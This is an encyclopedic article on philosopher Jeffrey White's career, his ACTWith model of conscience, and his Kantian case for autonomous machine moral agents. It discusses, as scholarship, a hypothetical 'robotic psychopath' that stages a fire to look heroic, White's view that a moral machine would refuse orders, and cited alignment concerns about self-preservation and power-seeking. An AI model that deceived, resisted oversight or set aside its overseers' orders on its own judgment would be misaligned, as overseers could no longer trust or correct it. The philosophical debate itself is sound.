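# Jeffrey White: career and work in machine ethics and cognitive neurorobotics

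## Education, academic posts and publishing record

Jeffrey White is a philosopher of artificial intelligence and cognitive science who studies how moral agency works in people and whether it could arise in a machine. They trained in chemistry and philosophy and have taught in South Korea and the Netherlands. Since 2017 they have been a visiting researcher at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan. They also edit the Open Forum, a section of the journal *AI and Society*.

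Most of White's writing belongs to machine ethics, the study of what it would take to build an artificial moral agent, which is a machine that can act for moral reasons and that others can judge by moral standards. Robot ethics concerns the effects of robots on people and society, such as lost jobs or accidents, and does not require assuming that robots have morals of their own.

White's other field is cognitive neurorobotics, in which researchers study how minds work by building robots run by brain-inspired neural networks. In their 2022 review, *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, Tani and White say the field aims to work out the dynamics behind phenomena that emerge when an embodied agent acts among objects in a world it shares with humans. White has also written more recent papers on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act according to human values.

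### Degrees and teaching posts

Most of the biographical record comes from White's own CVs, one from 2023-24 and a fuller one from 2026. Institutional pages support parts of it.

White earned bachelor's degrees in philosophy and chemistry at Bowling Green State University in Ohio in 1996. In 2001 he earned an MA in philosophy, with a bioethics qualification, and an MS in chemistry at Cleveland State University. His earlier CV lists two years as a laboratory technician and assistant at Bowling Green and three years as a graduate assistant in both subjects at Cleveland State. He completed a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Missouri in 2006, after five years as a teaching assistant there.

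White's dissertation, *Conscience: toward the mechanism of morality*, set out an information-processing model of conscience. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist known for CLARION, a hybrid computer model of the mind, sat on the doctoral committee, according to OIST's notice for a seminar White gave in June 2026 (*Authentic Purpose*, 2026). In a profile on OIST's *Members* page, White credits Sun's book *Duality of Mind* as an inspiration. White later reviewed Sun's volume on grounding the social sciences in the cognitive sciences.

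Neither CV lists a post between 2006 and 2010. During that time, White gave a guest lecture at Seoul National University and had several papers at the 2008 World Congress of Philosophy, also in Seoul. The CVs list four papers from the congress proceedings, while PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists six. One of the two extra papers introduced ACTWith, White's four-mode model of conscience.

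From 2010 to 2015 White was an assistant professor in humanities and social sciences at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. They taught introductory philosophy, ethics and philosophy of mind, and from 2013 a course in robot ethics. The byline of White (2015), *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, confirms the department. From 2015 to 2016 White held a research post in cognitive robotics at the same university. Jun Tani, the roboticist White has worked with most closely, ran a laboratory at KAIST before moving to Okinawa, and White and Tani's first joint paper appeared in 2016. Their collaboration probably began at KAIST, although the CVs do not name the head of the robotics group there.

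White then spent 2018 to 2020 as an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Most of the teaching was ethics for students of computer science, business, communication, psychology and mechanical engineering, often during the semester of their graduation projects. Classes usually had a hundred or more students. The course closest to White's research was a graduate course in the ethics of technology with about twenty students, where White lectured on machine ethics in 2020. In spring 2021 White held a three-month remote senior lectureship at Eindhoven, supporting a project course on data, health, mobility and energy.

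White's Lisbon affiliations also began in 2021, with a post as associate researcher at NOVA-LINCS, a computer science laboratory, that lasted until 2022. Since 2022, White has belonged to the Mind, Cognition and Knowledge Group at IFILNOVA, the philosophy institute of NOVA University. White's title there is "Collaborator" in the earlier CV and "Research Fellow" on IFILNOVA's *Jeffrey White* page. The work in Lisbon concerns the self and abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

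The Twente post is well established, because OIST recorded it independently in its *FY2018 Annual Report* and *FY2019 Annual Report*. The IFILNOVA page matches the CVs on White's teaching at two Dutch universities between 2018 and 2021, but it is written in the first person, evidently by White, so it adds little as a check. The same is true of the profile on OIST's members page. The degrees before the doctorate and the details of the Eindhoven appointment come from the CVs.

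### The affiliation with OIST

White is a visiting researcher in OIST's Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit, which Tani leads, and is not a member of the faculty. Sources describe the position differently. White's 2026 CV lists OIST first under "Research Appointments", from 2017 to the present, without the word "visiting", so a reader of that CV alone could take it for a staff position. White's 2023-24 CV lists it as "Visiting researcher", and the PhilPeople profile has "Other (Part-time)".

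The OIST unit opened in September 2017, and its first report, for fiscal 2018, lists White as a visiting researcher. He has the same title in OIST's *FY2020 Annual Report*, *FY2021 Annual Report*, *FY2022 Annual Report*, *CNRU Annual Report FY2024* (2025) and *Annual Report FY2025 Tani Unit* (2026). The last two list him twice, once among the unit's research personnel and once in a short list of outside collaborators.

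The reports are less reliable about White's other employers. OIST's collaborator lists for 2024 and 2025 place White at NOVA-LINCS, an affiliation that ends in 2022 in White's CVs. The unit also described its joint research as work with "Prof. Jeff White, Twente University" until fiscal 2022, well after the Twente post had ended. Nobody seems to have updated these entries.

White gives 2017 as the start of his visiting affiliation with OIST, and he gave a seminar there that year on the prospects for fully autonomous artificial moral agents. But he signed a paper that autumn as an independent scholar. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a visiting affiliation does not make the host an employer.

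OIST first described White's visits as a joint project with Tani to analyse the results of robot experiments for what they might reveal about consciousness and selves. By fiscal 2020 it described the work as model studies of "primitive and narrative selves". White is a philosopher working alongside the unit's engineers. The unit's publication lists for fiscal 2024 and 2025 include no paper by White, but the relationship continues. The June 2026 seminar, held at the unit, dealt with how a sense of purpose develops in adolescence and what that might offer future robot experiments.

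### Editorial work

White was the founding editor of three subject areas on PhilPapers, the main online index of philosophical writing, and edited them between 2015 and 2024. The areas were the ethics of artificial intelligence, machine ethics, and the moral status of artificial systems. By White's own account, White filled them with thousands of publications from many disciplines. PhilPapers editors decide which works belong under a heading, which gives them some influence over what newcomers to the field find first.

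White edited the Student Forum of the Springer journal *AI and Society* from 2022 to 2024, according to the IFILNOVA page, and has edited its Open Forum since 2024, according to OIST. White also co-chaired the session on the philosophy of artificial intelligence at the 2018 World Congress of Philosophy in Beijing, and reviews for many journals, including *Minds and Machines* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

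### The record in *AI and Society*

In the 2026 CV, White lists 22 single-authored papers and chapters, eight co-authored pieces, four book reviews and one edited volume. White has not published a monograph but is still revising a roughly ten-year-old, book-length draft on conscience. *AI and Society* has been White's main outlet since 2016.

| Year of issue | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization | Article |
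| 2019 | Dreyfus on the "Fringe" | Article |
| 2020 | The role of robotics and AI in technologically mediated human evolution | Article |
| 2022 | Autonomous Reboot: Aristotle, autonomy and the ends of machine ethics | Article |
| 2022 | Autonomous Reboot: Kant, the categorical imperative, and contemporary challenges for machine ethicists | Article |
| 2023 | Discoverability (on a book by Lorenzo Magnani) | Book review |
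| 2023 | Artificial thinking and doomsday projections | Editorial, with three co-authors |
| 2024 | Augmenting Morality through Ethics Education | Article |
| 2024 | Consilience and AI as technological prostheses | Editorial |
| In press | LLMs, Academic Publication, and Institutional Control | Editorial, with five co-authors |

White's first three articles came out before White held any editorial role at the journal. The later pieces appeared while White held such roles, and three of them are editorials, which comment on the field. Counting every title as a research article would therefore overstate White's research output.

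The 2016 article, which appeared online in October 2015, concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom holds that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very likely go extinct before it reaches a "post-human" stage of technological maturity; very few post-human civilizations care to run many simulations of their ancestors; or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. White wants to modify the second. White argues that a civilization like ours probably needs large and psychologically realistic social simulations to avoid destroying itself, so the civilizations that survive will tend to run simulations, which supports Bostrom's conclusion. White uses the same point to answer critics who compare simulated people to brains in vats, deceived by their keepers. White replies that scientists who simulate a society to solve its problems have no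 need to deceive anyone inside.

White says that simulations become more useful as they become more realistic, though only "to a degree". The difficulty is that a government might learn all it needed from a model whose simulated citizens had no experiences. Survival would then depend on simulation, but this would not make it any more likely that we are in one. Twente's research portal shows ten Scopus citations for White's simulation paper and fourteen for the 2022 review with Tani.

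In his 2019 article *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, White considers the future of thinking machines by revisiting a 1965 forecast by Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who became the best-known early critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus said that nothing could be done "directly" toward machines with human-like intelligence, and advised researchers to aim for a symbiosis in which computers process discrete symbols and people do the rest.

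The 2020 article, which went online a year earlier (White 2019), returns to simulation with a more practical purpose. Its subtitle calls it a proposal, and it suggests combining existing programs of computational modelling into a platform for informing public policy. The platform would link models at different levels of organization by describing them all in terms of biological cognition. It would then predict the harm that rival plans would do to people and the environment in the short and long term. White expects that building on established research would lower the starting costs and speed up development.

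The two "Autonomous Reboot" papers of 2022 answer Ryan Tonkens's challenge about whether an artificial agent could be moral in Kant's sense. The 2024 article applies the ACTWith model to teaching ethics.

The 2023 editorial, *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections*, is written as an exchange among four scholars associated with the journal. White, Brandt and colleagues (2023) discuss where AI is going, covering trust, ethics and safety. They all object that both artificial thinking and predictions of doom involve an "engineered divorce" from human embodiment, the fact that people think and live as bodies. This objection concerns how people frame the risks of AI and does not by itself show that any particular risk is small.

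White's later editorials are short. In the one on consilience, he starts from the biologist Edward Wilson's description of human history as an accumulation of "environmental prostheses" and warns that changes to complex natural systems can be irreversible. The one in press is about large language models and academic publishing.

### Collaborators and influences

Tani is White's most frequent co-author. In 2016 and 2017 the two published a three-part series on consciousness and robots in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, and they later published the 2022 review. Tani supplied the robot experiments they discussed.

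White has published one book, *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology* (IGI Global, 2015), a collection he co-edited with Rick Searle. It came out at the end of his teaching years at KAIST, before any of his *AI and Society* articles had appeared in an issue.

The other three participants in the 2023 exchange were Dietrich Brandt, Jan Söffner and Larry Stapleton. Brandt is a retired professor from Aachen whose field was learning and knowledge management. White and the three of them wrote a follow-up article for the website *The Academic* in 2024. That year White also moderated a panel on AI and social stability at a conference of the International Federation of Automatic Control, an engineering body. Söffner, who teaches at Zeppelin University in Germany, also had White as a guest on Luft zum Denken, a podcast made from a ten-session course. The episode, *Artificial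 Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, used the simulation paper as background and included an interview of about an hour and a discussion among students.

Lorenzo Magnani, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Pavia, has probably shaped White's work as much as anyone on this list, though the two have never been co-authors. Magnani writes about abduction and how objects and surroundings carry part of our moral thinking. White spoke at the conferences on model-based reasoning associated with Magnani, in Brazil in 2009 and Italy in 2012, and introduced the ACTWith model to that audience in a 2010 volume Magnani co-edited. White compared Magnani's ideas with Luciano Floridi's information ethics in a 2011 article on nonviolent social change, reviewed two of Magnani's books, and contributed a chapter on "self-abduction" to a 2025 collection in Magnani's honour. The three scholars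 White names as research references are Magnani, Gill and Tani.

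## A model of conscience for people and machines

White came to machine ethics by asking what conscience is. White's 2006 dissertation treated it as a kind of information processing. A later article, *Augmenting Morality through Ethics Education*, traces the idea to a computer model of learning and to brain-imaging research, which White interpreted in terms of dynamic systems and applied to traditional ethics. If conscience is a kind of information processing, a machine might in principle have a conscience. This possibility connects White's work on people with the work on artificial moral agents.

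White pursued the subject in a book manuscript, *Conscience, the mechanism of morality*, which has fifteen chapters and more than 460 pages before its bibliography. Socrates is its model of a conscientious life. In the preface, White contrasts a person with a rock, which heats and cools with its surroundings. A person has a limited ability to open to some things in the world and close to others, and White locates human freedom in that ability.

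In 2010 White expected the book to come out that year. The teaching article mentions a monograph ready for publication, but the book is still a draft. The delay affects readers of his shorter papers, which refer them to the book for fuller arguments about homeostasis and free will.

White's short congress paper, *Conscience* (2008), presents the ACTWith model as a synthesis of Socratic philosophy, neurology and artificial intelligence. White set the model out more fully two years later.

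### Conscience as an extension of homeostasis

In *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, White (2010) describes conscience as the steering mechanism of the whole embodied agent. He argues that it must be more than the inner voice people often think of, which warns them against doing wrong, because it has to work at every level where an agent selects its ends in order to reject some and let others pass.

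White's biological starting point is homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself stable while its surroundings change. An organism has to find its balance in every situation it enters, and this is easier in some situations than in others. A clam fixed to the sea floor can only open and close in response to what the tide brings, but a more complex animal can look for better conditions. An organism that can compare situations will seek those that feel good and avoid those that feel bad. White sees conscience as a more developed form of this same process.

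White also finds support in the parts of the word "conscience". "Con" means together, and White reads "science" very broadly, as the situation in which a person acts and tries to understand. On this reading, conscience brings together situations, each felt from the inside, and the agent learns from this how they differ in value. This analysis of the word illustrates the theory more than it supports it, since the argument depends on the biology.

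In a longer chapter, *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, White proposes energy as a measure of situations that people and machines could share. Agents tend toward situations in which they can meet their needs with the least energy. White, for example, feels uncomfortable when the television remote control is lost, but felt no such discomfort before remote controls existed, because there was no easier situation to compare with. Information can also save energy. A soldier spends energy climbing a hill, but the view from the top reduces the energy needed for later tasks. White pictures conscience as a spring stretched between the present situation and a possible better one, and the tension in the spring is the motive to act.

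White suggests that all agency may reduce to conscientious agency, and in the teaching article he calls the model a general theory of cognition. A theory that applies to a clam as well as to a person has to explain what makes some of the person's choices moral ones. White says that the process becomes recognisable as conscience only in sufficiently complex organisms, such as human beings. This identifies the organisms in which morality appears, but it doesn't explain how morality differs from other ways of seeking comfort.

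### Architecture before moral theory

In White's approach, the designer of an artificial moral agent first specifies its architecture, meaning the basic operations a moral agent needs and how information passes between them, and then sees what morality arises when the architecture works properly. Some other writers start by choosing a moral theory and then ask how to program it.

In the longer chapter, White argues that rules can conflict in a complicated environment, and that a machine with only rules has nothing to fall back on when none applies. People revise their principles when they make mistakes, and a machine that could not do so would be, in White's phrase, "a very complicated thermostat". He prefers a hybrid system, in which a neural network learns from experience while a second level holds explicit rules. Designers could give such a machine initial principles, which it would then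 test and refine.

Colin Allen and colleagues had suggested that it might be acceptable to program a machine to be incapable of moral failure. White objects that an agent that cannot make a moral mistake is unlikely to be able to judge whether an action is right. But his approach also has a drawback, because designers have to wait to see what his architecture produces, whereas they would already know a rule they had written themselves.

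### The four modes and the cycle

ACTWith stands for "As-if Coming to Terms With", after the model's two levels. At the "as-if" level, the agent feels out a situation as if it were in it. At the "coming to terms with" level, the agent reasons about what it has felt and defines the situation. Each level can be open or closed to new information, which gives four modes. White labels each mode with two letters, feeling first, so "o/c" means open in feeling and closed in reasoning.

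| Mode | What the agent does | Personality if the mode becomes a habit |
|---|---|---|
| o/c | Feels the situation, but understands it only through past experience | Warm and sympathetic, but "flaky" |
| o/o | Feels the situation and lets it change its understanding | The saint |
| c/o | Stops taking in feeling and works out what the situation means | Cold and calculating, but interested in explanations |
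| c/c | Acts or reflects on the understanding it has reached | Selfish and arrogant; at the extreme, the psychopath |

The personalities, which come from the 2010 paper, are illustrations, and White does not think a real person stays in one mode. The longer chapter adds two policemen. The o/c officer puts emotion before law and lets people go if they meant no harm. The c/o officer dutifully records their testimony and holds that the law is the law. A person may also use different modes for different people, for example by being fully open to their own prospects but closed to everyone else's.

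White takes the model's two-level, bottom-up design from Ron Sun's CLARION. He draws the closed modes from research on disgust, which makes people pull away from things, and the open modes from research on mirroring, in which seeing another person act or feel sets off some of the same processes in the observer. He borrows the general function of each mechanism but does not specify the brain circuits or software that would carry it out.

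Normally the agent passes through all four modes in the order o/c, o/o, c/o, c/c, and then returns to o/c. White calls this cycle "the beating heart of conscience" because it takes information in and sends action out. *Models of Moral Cognition* (White 2013) offers another image, an inchworm ridden by a mollusc. The inchworm stretches forward to feel out a new situation while its tail stays in the old one, and the mollusc opens to take in what the inchworm has found. The agent can then compare the two situations before it commits itself.

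The table oddly assigns the c/c mode to the psychopath, although it is also the step at which everyone acts, including the saint. White handles this better in the later teaching article, where the c/c style is merely "active" and psychopathy is an imbalance across the whole cycle. The psychopath gives too little to the two modes that are open to feeling, so other people's situations never come to matter much, however well the psychopath reasons about them.

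### The man on the manhole cover

In White's main example, a cold and lonely passer-by comes upon a man in rags sitting over a steaming manhole cover on an icy street. The steam is the man's only source of heat, but it soaks him, and in the wind it freezes in his beard. He has sores on his lips, and his feet are bloody in ragged boots.

Suppose first that the passer-by opens to the man, which may require overcoming disgust. In the first step (o/c), the passer-by feels the man's situation in the light of past experience, perhaps of having been cold. In the second (o/o), the passer-by tries to understand the situation as the man does, by talking to him or watching him closely. In the third (c/o), the situation sinks in, and the passer-by feels the difference between the man's position and their own. White says that being "moved" by compassion results from this process. In the last step (c/c),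 the passer-by reflects, and then either opens again to learn more or acts, perhaps by giving the man something, and moves on with a changed understanding.

In the closed case, the passer-by sees the man, shuts him out in disgust and thinks about something pleasant, such as a past trip to Disney World. The cycle continues with the passer-by's own past and future situations, but without the man. Because the cycle continues even then, White holds that nobody literally lacks a conscience. People who seem to lack one fail to use certain modes when they should, and repeating this failure makes them habitually immoral or amoral.

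White admits that closing has advantages. In a society that rewards selfishness, closed people tend to gain wealth and position, while open people carry a growing burden as they notice more people in trouble.

The example shows how two people with the same mental abilities could treat the same man differently, but it shows less clearly why one opens and the other closes. White explains the difference mainly by habit. This makes it hard to see how a person with closed habits would ever begin to change, though White's practical answer is training.

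### Use in ethics courses

The teaching article appeared online in 2024 and in print in *AI and Society* in 2025. White wrote it in response to Jessica Morley and colleagues, who had surveyed AI practitioners and found they wanted something easier to act on than abstract principles. Morley's group recommended empathy exercises, and White offers the ACTWith model as a way to run them. Students learn to take up another person's situation as if it were their own, and to notice when they are opening or closing.

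One exercise concerns a fictional start-up that experiments with "brains-on-chips" made from stem cells. A member of the research team has broken a non-disclosure agreement and spoken to the press. In the usual assignment, students write an essay that applies three ethical theories to the disclosure. In White's version, they draw a diagram of everyone with a stake in the company, assess the risks, and present slides that use the four steps to find risks that are not obvious, which requires them to take the position of a neighbour, a supplier or a competitor. White thought this would also prevent cheating, since no AI could produce such work at the time, but current models can.

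At Twente in spring 2020, White divided the steps of the cycle among groups of students. Some looked for dangerous situations, others brought in more points of view, and others planned action and arranged for feedback. The groups had to share their findings with one another, as the departments of a company would.

In a 2019 graduate course, students compared the model with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a scheme first applied to combat pilots. They discussed reports that post-traumatic stress is as common among drone operators as among combat soldiers. White suggested that distance deprives operators of emotional information, and that they may brood while trying to reconstruct it. Military users of the OODA loop want to complete it faster than an opponent, whereas White wants people to stay in the other person's situation long enough to revise their own assumptions.

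### What evidence there is

In the abstract of the 2025 printed version, White reports successful use of the model in technology ethics courses in the Netherlands and South Korea. In the body of the article, White bases this on positive course feedback and on having used the model to design more than thirty courses, for thousands of students, on two continents. But White states that nobody has studied whether the model is an effective teaching tool. All the classroom examples in the article come from the Netherlands.

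Positive feedback is weak evidence here because students may not judge their own empathy accurately enough to tell whether a course has improved it. White cites Sanz and colleagues, who tested the empathy of first-year students in Argentina and Spain. The scores were low, and the students seemed to overestimate their ability to take another person's perspective. White proposes similar surveys, which would be a better test, especially if they included students taught in some other way.

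White's 2026 article in the *Journal of Moral Education*, *Exploiting isomorphisms*, begins with Seanna Moran's work on prosocial purpose, meaning a purpose in life that benefits others, and with a four-step account of moral development by Moran and colleagues. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, White compares this account with other models and argues that they look alike because they represent common neurological processes. White supports this explanation by surveying cognitive science research on how those processes develop.

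White had been noting such similarities for years. *Models of Moral Cognition* matches the ACTWith steps to Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and to a decision procedure by the philosopher Paul Thagard. The teaching article adds comparisons with ethics workshops at Google and several other schemes.

Either a shared basis in the brain or a loose method of matching would explain these matches. White's treatment of a passage from Adam Smith suggests that the method is fairly loose. Smith describes how we imagine ourselves in a suffering person's place, and White labels each phrase with a mode. The passage makes up one trip around the cycle and the start of another in the 2013 paper, but two full trips and the start of a third in the teaching article. "We enter as it were into his body" is o/o in one version and c/o in the other. If one sentence can fit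 the model in two ways, the model's fit with many theories is weak evidence about the brain. A stronger test would be to have independent readers label the same texts and see whether they agree.

The model has not been tested in a machine either. White designed it to be independent of any particular hardware or software, and none of the papers discussed here describes a program or robot that runs it. In the longer chapter, White predicts that a machine built on the model would meet scenes like the one on the icy street many times, with variations, and would extract general rules from them. These should include something like a rule against placing others in circumstances that one would not choose for oneself. White calls this a weighty claim and says there is only one way to test it: "we must build it".

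### Whether openness settles what to do

Even if the model describes compassion correctly, feeling another person's situation may not tell an agent what it ought to do. White's own example does not settle this, since the compassionate passer-by only "perhaps" gives the man some charity. The problem is more serious when people's interests conflict. The sympathetic policeman lets go a person who meant no harm, but someone may still have been harmed. An officer who opened to both of them would feel for both and still have to decide between them.

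*Models of Moral Cognition* criticises theories that rest morality on evolved feelings, because an account of such feelings may describe what people do but does not establish what they should do. White answers that people also form ideals, through reasoning and by admiring others, and measure possible actions against them. Just before acting, in the c/c step, the agent anticipates the kind of person the action would make it. If that person falls short of the ideal, the agent feels disgust at its future self, and conscience vetoes the action. White also gives conscience the more general aim of moving an agent toward situations with the least strain between its own position and the positions of others, now and in the future.

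Least strain comes closest to a standard for deciding. It would at least require the policeman to consider the injured person. But White gives no rule for adding up strain across people, so it does not yet show whether to prefer a small burden on many people or a heavy burden on one. The veto is only as good as the ideal behind it, so someone who admires ruthlessness could act ruthlessly and feel no disgust.

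White accepts that much depends on whom the agent has to admire, and says in the longer chapter that without good examples, doing the right thing is a matter of luck. This limits what the architecture-first method can achieve, because some of the moral content has to come from outside the architecture. For machines, it would come from the people around them, so White concludes that we cannot expect an artificial agent to act morally if we cannot show it how.

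## The argument that a machine could be a moral agent in Kant's sense

In *Autonomous Reboot*, White argues that a machine with a conscience would be a full moral agent, with the standing of a person, if it were autonomous in the sense used by the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. White's model of conscience does not settle this question by itself. For Kant, an autonomous agent follows laws it gives itself. A robot that only operates without supervision does not qualify, because someone else chose its goals.

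White made the argument in two versions. The first is a 53-page manuscript from his years at KAIST, dated to early 2014 by its bibliography. He later divided the material into two 2022 articles in *AI and Society*, one on Aristotle and one on Kant, which first appeared online in 2020. Both versions conclude that people ought to build machines that are moral agents in Kant's sense.

The manuscript discusses Aristotle in only a few pages. PhilArchive's reference list for the first article adds several works on virtue, such as Howard Curzer's *Aristotle and the Virtues*, and includes none of the manuscript's sources on how living things produce themselves. That list may be incomplete, so White may have kept the biology.

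### Tonkens's challenge

White is responding to the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's 2009 paper "A challenge for machine ethics". Tonkens complained that people often ask whether engineers can build a given moral framework into a machine, but never whether they should, and he used Kant's ethics as his example.

Kant held that moral duties rest on one principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways. One version says that an agent may act only on a principle it could want everyone to follow, as if it were a law of nature. White mentions Kant's example of a borrower who promises to repay money but knows that he cannot. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the borrower's promise would be useless. Another version says that an agent must never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end, meaning someone whose own purposes count. Kant also describes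 a kingdom of ends, an ideal community of rational beings who each make its common laws and are subject to them.

As White quotes and paraphrases it, Tonkens's case against a Kantian machine runs as follows:

1. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free, and a free agent must be able to do wrong.
2. People would build the agent to serve human purposes, so they would be treating it merely as a means.
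3. They would also be asking it to follow rules that forbid its own creation, which is hypocritical.
4. The agent would apply the same rules to itself and find its own existence "morally abhorrent".
5. If it really were an end in itself, it would deserve rights and a status like those of human beings. Tonkens assumes that machine ethicists do not want this, and says that anyone who does must give reasons.

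Tonkens adds that machine ethicists want a robot whose rules determine everything it does, so that it always acts ethically. Such a robot would not be free. The field therefore fails whether or not it can build a Kantian agent. White sets aside the case where engineers fail to build one, since their machines would still need human direction and would raise no new moral problem of this kind.

### Conscience and the duty to build

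White first replies that Tonkens has left out conscience. Kant thought that every moral being has a conscience, which absolves or condemns it for its actions, and that a person who follows their conscience has done all that anyone can demand. White concludes that an engineer who makes the agent in good conscience, and lets it exist as an end in itself, does not violate the categorical imperative. The agent then has no reason to be disgusted by its own existence.

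This is a reasonable answer to the charge of using the agent merely as a means. Parents may hope that a child will support them in old age and still raise the child as a person in their own right. But White's condition is strict, and a company would not meet it if it sold the agent to clean houses and shut it down for refusing. A clear conscience also does little to prevent error, because people have treated others very badly without feeling guilt.

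White later adds that a moral agent must be capable of self-disgust. Kant wrote that moral education works best on someone who dreads finding himself contemptible. But this person fears what he might do, and good conduct can relieve that fear. Tonkens's agent would be disgusted at having been made, which it could not change. White therefore still has to show that making it was not wrong.

White turns to Laszlo Versenyi, who in 1974 started from the same two versions of the categorical imperative as Tonkens and reached the opposite conclusion. Versenyi argued that a Kantian agent is an end in itself, whether its body is human or mechanical. The moral law requires us to pursue moral ends, which are not the same as human ends. If people can make robots that would also pursue moral ends, refusing to make them would neglect a natural gift, and nobody could want such neglect to become a universal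 law.

Versenyi's point about material is hard for a Kantian to reject, since Kant wrote about rational beings in general. The duty to build moral machines is more doubtful, because Kant thought people should develop their talents but left them much choice about which ones. A society that put the same effort into educating its children would also serve moral ends. Versenyi's argument therefore supports permission to build moral machines better than it supports an obligation.

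### Self-rule within a community

White also thinks Tonkens's idea of autonomy is too thin. The Greek word first applied to cities, which were autonomous when their members lived by their own laws rather than laws imposed from outside. White connects this with Aristotle's claim that human beings are political animals, who become fully themselves by taking part in justice. Kant moved the idea from the city to the individual, taking the sovereign as his model. Good monarchs identify their interests with those of the country and live under its laws. In the same way, an autonomous agent identifies its interests with the kingdom of ends and tries to bring it about.

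White uses this account to criticise military robotics. Tonkens describes a "killer robot" that could not hold its fire when given a sound order. White replies that a truly moral machine would disobey such an order if obeying meant serving injustice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the phrase "moral governor" for a pre-programmed system that guides a robot's conduct. White finds the phrase close to a contradiction, because an agent governed in that way is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. Autonomous agents may still follow orders and freely hand over control as members of a team or a family, so long as they can also refuse.

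White applies the same argument to rights. Kant bases dignity on autonomy, so a machine that governs itself has the same claim to dignity as a person who does. White says that any further condition, such as natural birth, "is beginning to look like prejudice". The machine's claim therefore doesn't depend on whether machine ethicists want machines with rights.

White says that what an agent's inner state feels like does not matter, because the capacity to be in that state is enough for autonomy. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen points to plausible views on which autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. If one of these views is right, White would have to show that a machine has experiences before claiming that its autonomy gives it dignity.

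### Autopoiesis, molecules and micelles

Tom Ziemke, who writes on emotion and autonomy in robots, had argued that people merely ascribe autonomy to robots, while true autonomy comes from the way living things organise themselves. In response, White looks for a natural process that people and machines might share. He starts with autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps together the chemical processes that make it. The cell stays alive only while this cycle continues, which requires it to stay out of balance with its surroundings.

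White extends this idea in steps:

- An organism changes its surroundings and comes to depend on the changes. Together they form a niche, the fit with the world that the organism needs to stay in one piece.
- As in White's model of conscience, the organism seeks states with less strain, so it comes to value whatever helps it keep its balance. Here White draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio.
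- Some organisms can "decouple" from their surroundings, which means acting on internal processes and not only reacting to what is in front of them. They can then compare possible situations.
- With language and other symbols, an agent can put its principles into words and test them against the categorical imperative. The best niche it can imagine is the kingdom of ends.

White takes some illustrations from chemistry. A handbook shows a molecule in its least strained shape, an ideal that would require absolute zero and no outside interference. Real molecules are constantly pushed from one strained shape to another and pass through the ideal one briefly, if at all. White sees this as a first form of the pull toward ideals. White illustrates decoupling with a micelle, a tiny cluster of soap-like molecules whose outer layer shields its interior from the surrounding water, and calls an agent's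 principles "moral micelles" because they give the agent an inner world from which to act.

White's training in chemistry probably influenced his choice of these examples, but this is an inference, since the manuscript does not mention it. The micelles also come from a review of autopoiesis by P. L. Luisi.

### The cat and the fire

An observer trying to tell whether a robot is a moral agent would naturally start with what it does. White imagines a robot ordered to clean a house. It notices that a neighbour's house is on fire with a cat inside, and stops sweeping to help. It watches from nearby, talks to witnesses, contacts the fire department and sees that the fire is some way from the cat. Then it reaches through a window, pulls the cat out and holds it until someone suitable can take it.

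White says this invites us to regard the robot as autonomous and moral, if it acted out of concern for the cat. The rescue also depends on what happened earlier. The cat comes easily because the robot, without being ordered to, has spent months or years getting on good terms with it, for instance by letting it lick egg off the breakfast plates before washing them.

White sees two difficulties. Without a fire, a robot that would have saved the cat might look just like one that would have gone on sweeping. A cunning robot, which White calls "the robotic psychopath", might also start the fire itself to look like a hero. Its movements during the rescue could be exactly the same as those of the robot that cared.

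A longer record of the robot's behaviour would help, since an investigator might find out who lit the fire. But a patient robot could feed the cat for years as part of its plan. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of good motives but not proof of them, in people as much as in robots.

White's solution is an artificial conscience that would compare the ends a robot is considering with its ideal, so that engineers could measure the tension between them. A light on the robot would turn from blue to red as it considered worse actions, and a number on its chest would record its moral performance. A robot with a good enough record might be allowed to cover the display. White thinks we could learn far more about a robot's intentions from such measurements than we can about a human being's.

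Like the veto in White's model of conscience, the panel would be only as good as the ideal it depends on. Suppose the robot's highest ideal was for people to admire it. Starting the fire and rescuing the cat would both fit that ideal, so the light would stay blue. To rule this out, engineers would already have to know that the robot had the right ideal, which is what they wanted to learn from the panel.

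### From self-maintenance to concern for everyone

The largest gap in the argument is the step from an agent's need to maintain itself to its concern for all rational beings. White says that an agent is autonomous to the degree that the world it creates supports its own creative agency. Since all human beings have the potential for autonomy, White includes "mankind in general" in the world the agent should aim for, and calls the kingdom of ends its "necessary end".

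An agent's niche has to include those it depends on, but it may leave out or exploit everyone else. Tyrants have maintained stable worlds that supported their own freedom of action while harming most of the people in them. White would answer that a tyrant is not truly autonomous, but that answer relies on Kant's definition of autonomy, not on the biology. White also quotes Kant as linking life with desire, which pulls an agent toward immediate needs and away from duty. On that view, morality has to restrain self-maintenance, among other things.

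Research on AI alignment gives a further reason for caution. Fourie (2025) lists self-preservation, power-seeking and resource acquisition among the instrumental goals that concern researchers, which are goals an AI system might pursue because they help it achieve others. Fourie also uses Aristotle, but treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. If that is right, current systems lack the self-given ends that White's agent needs.

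Patrick Hew proposed a related condition in 2014, that a machine can deserve moral praise only if its rules, and the mechanisms that supply them, do not come entirely from people outside it. He thought foreseeable technology was unlikely to meet this condition. It does not rule out White's agent in principle, since children also get their first values from other people and can become autonomous by examining those values and rejecting some of them.

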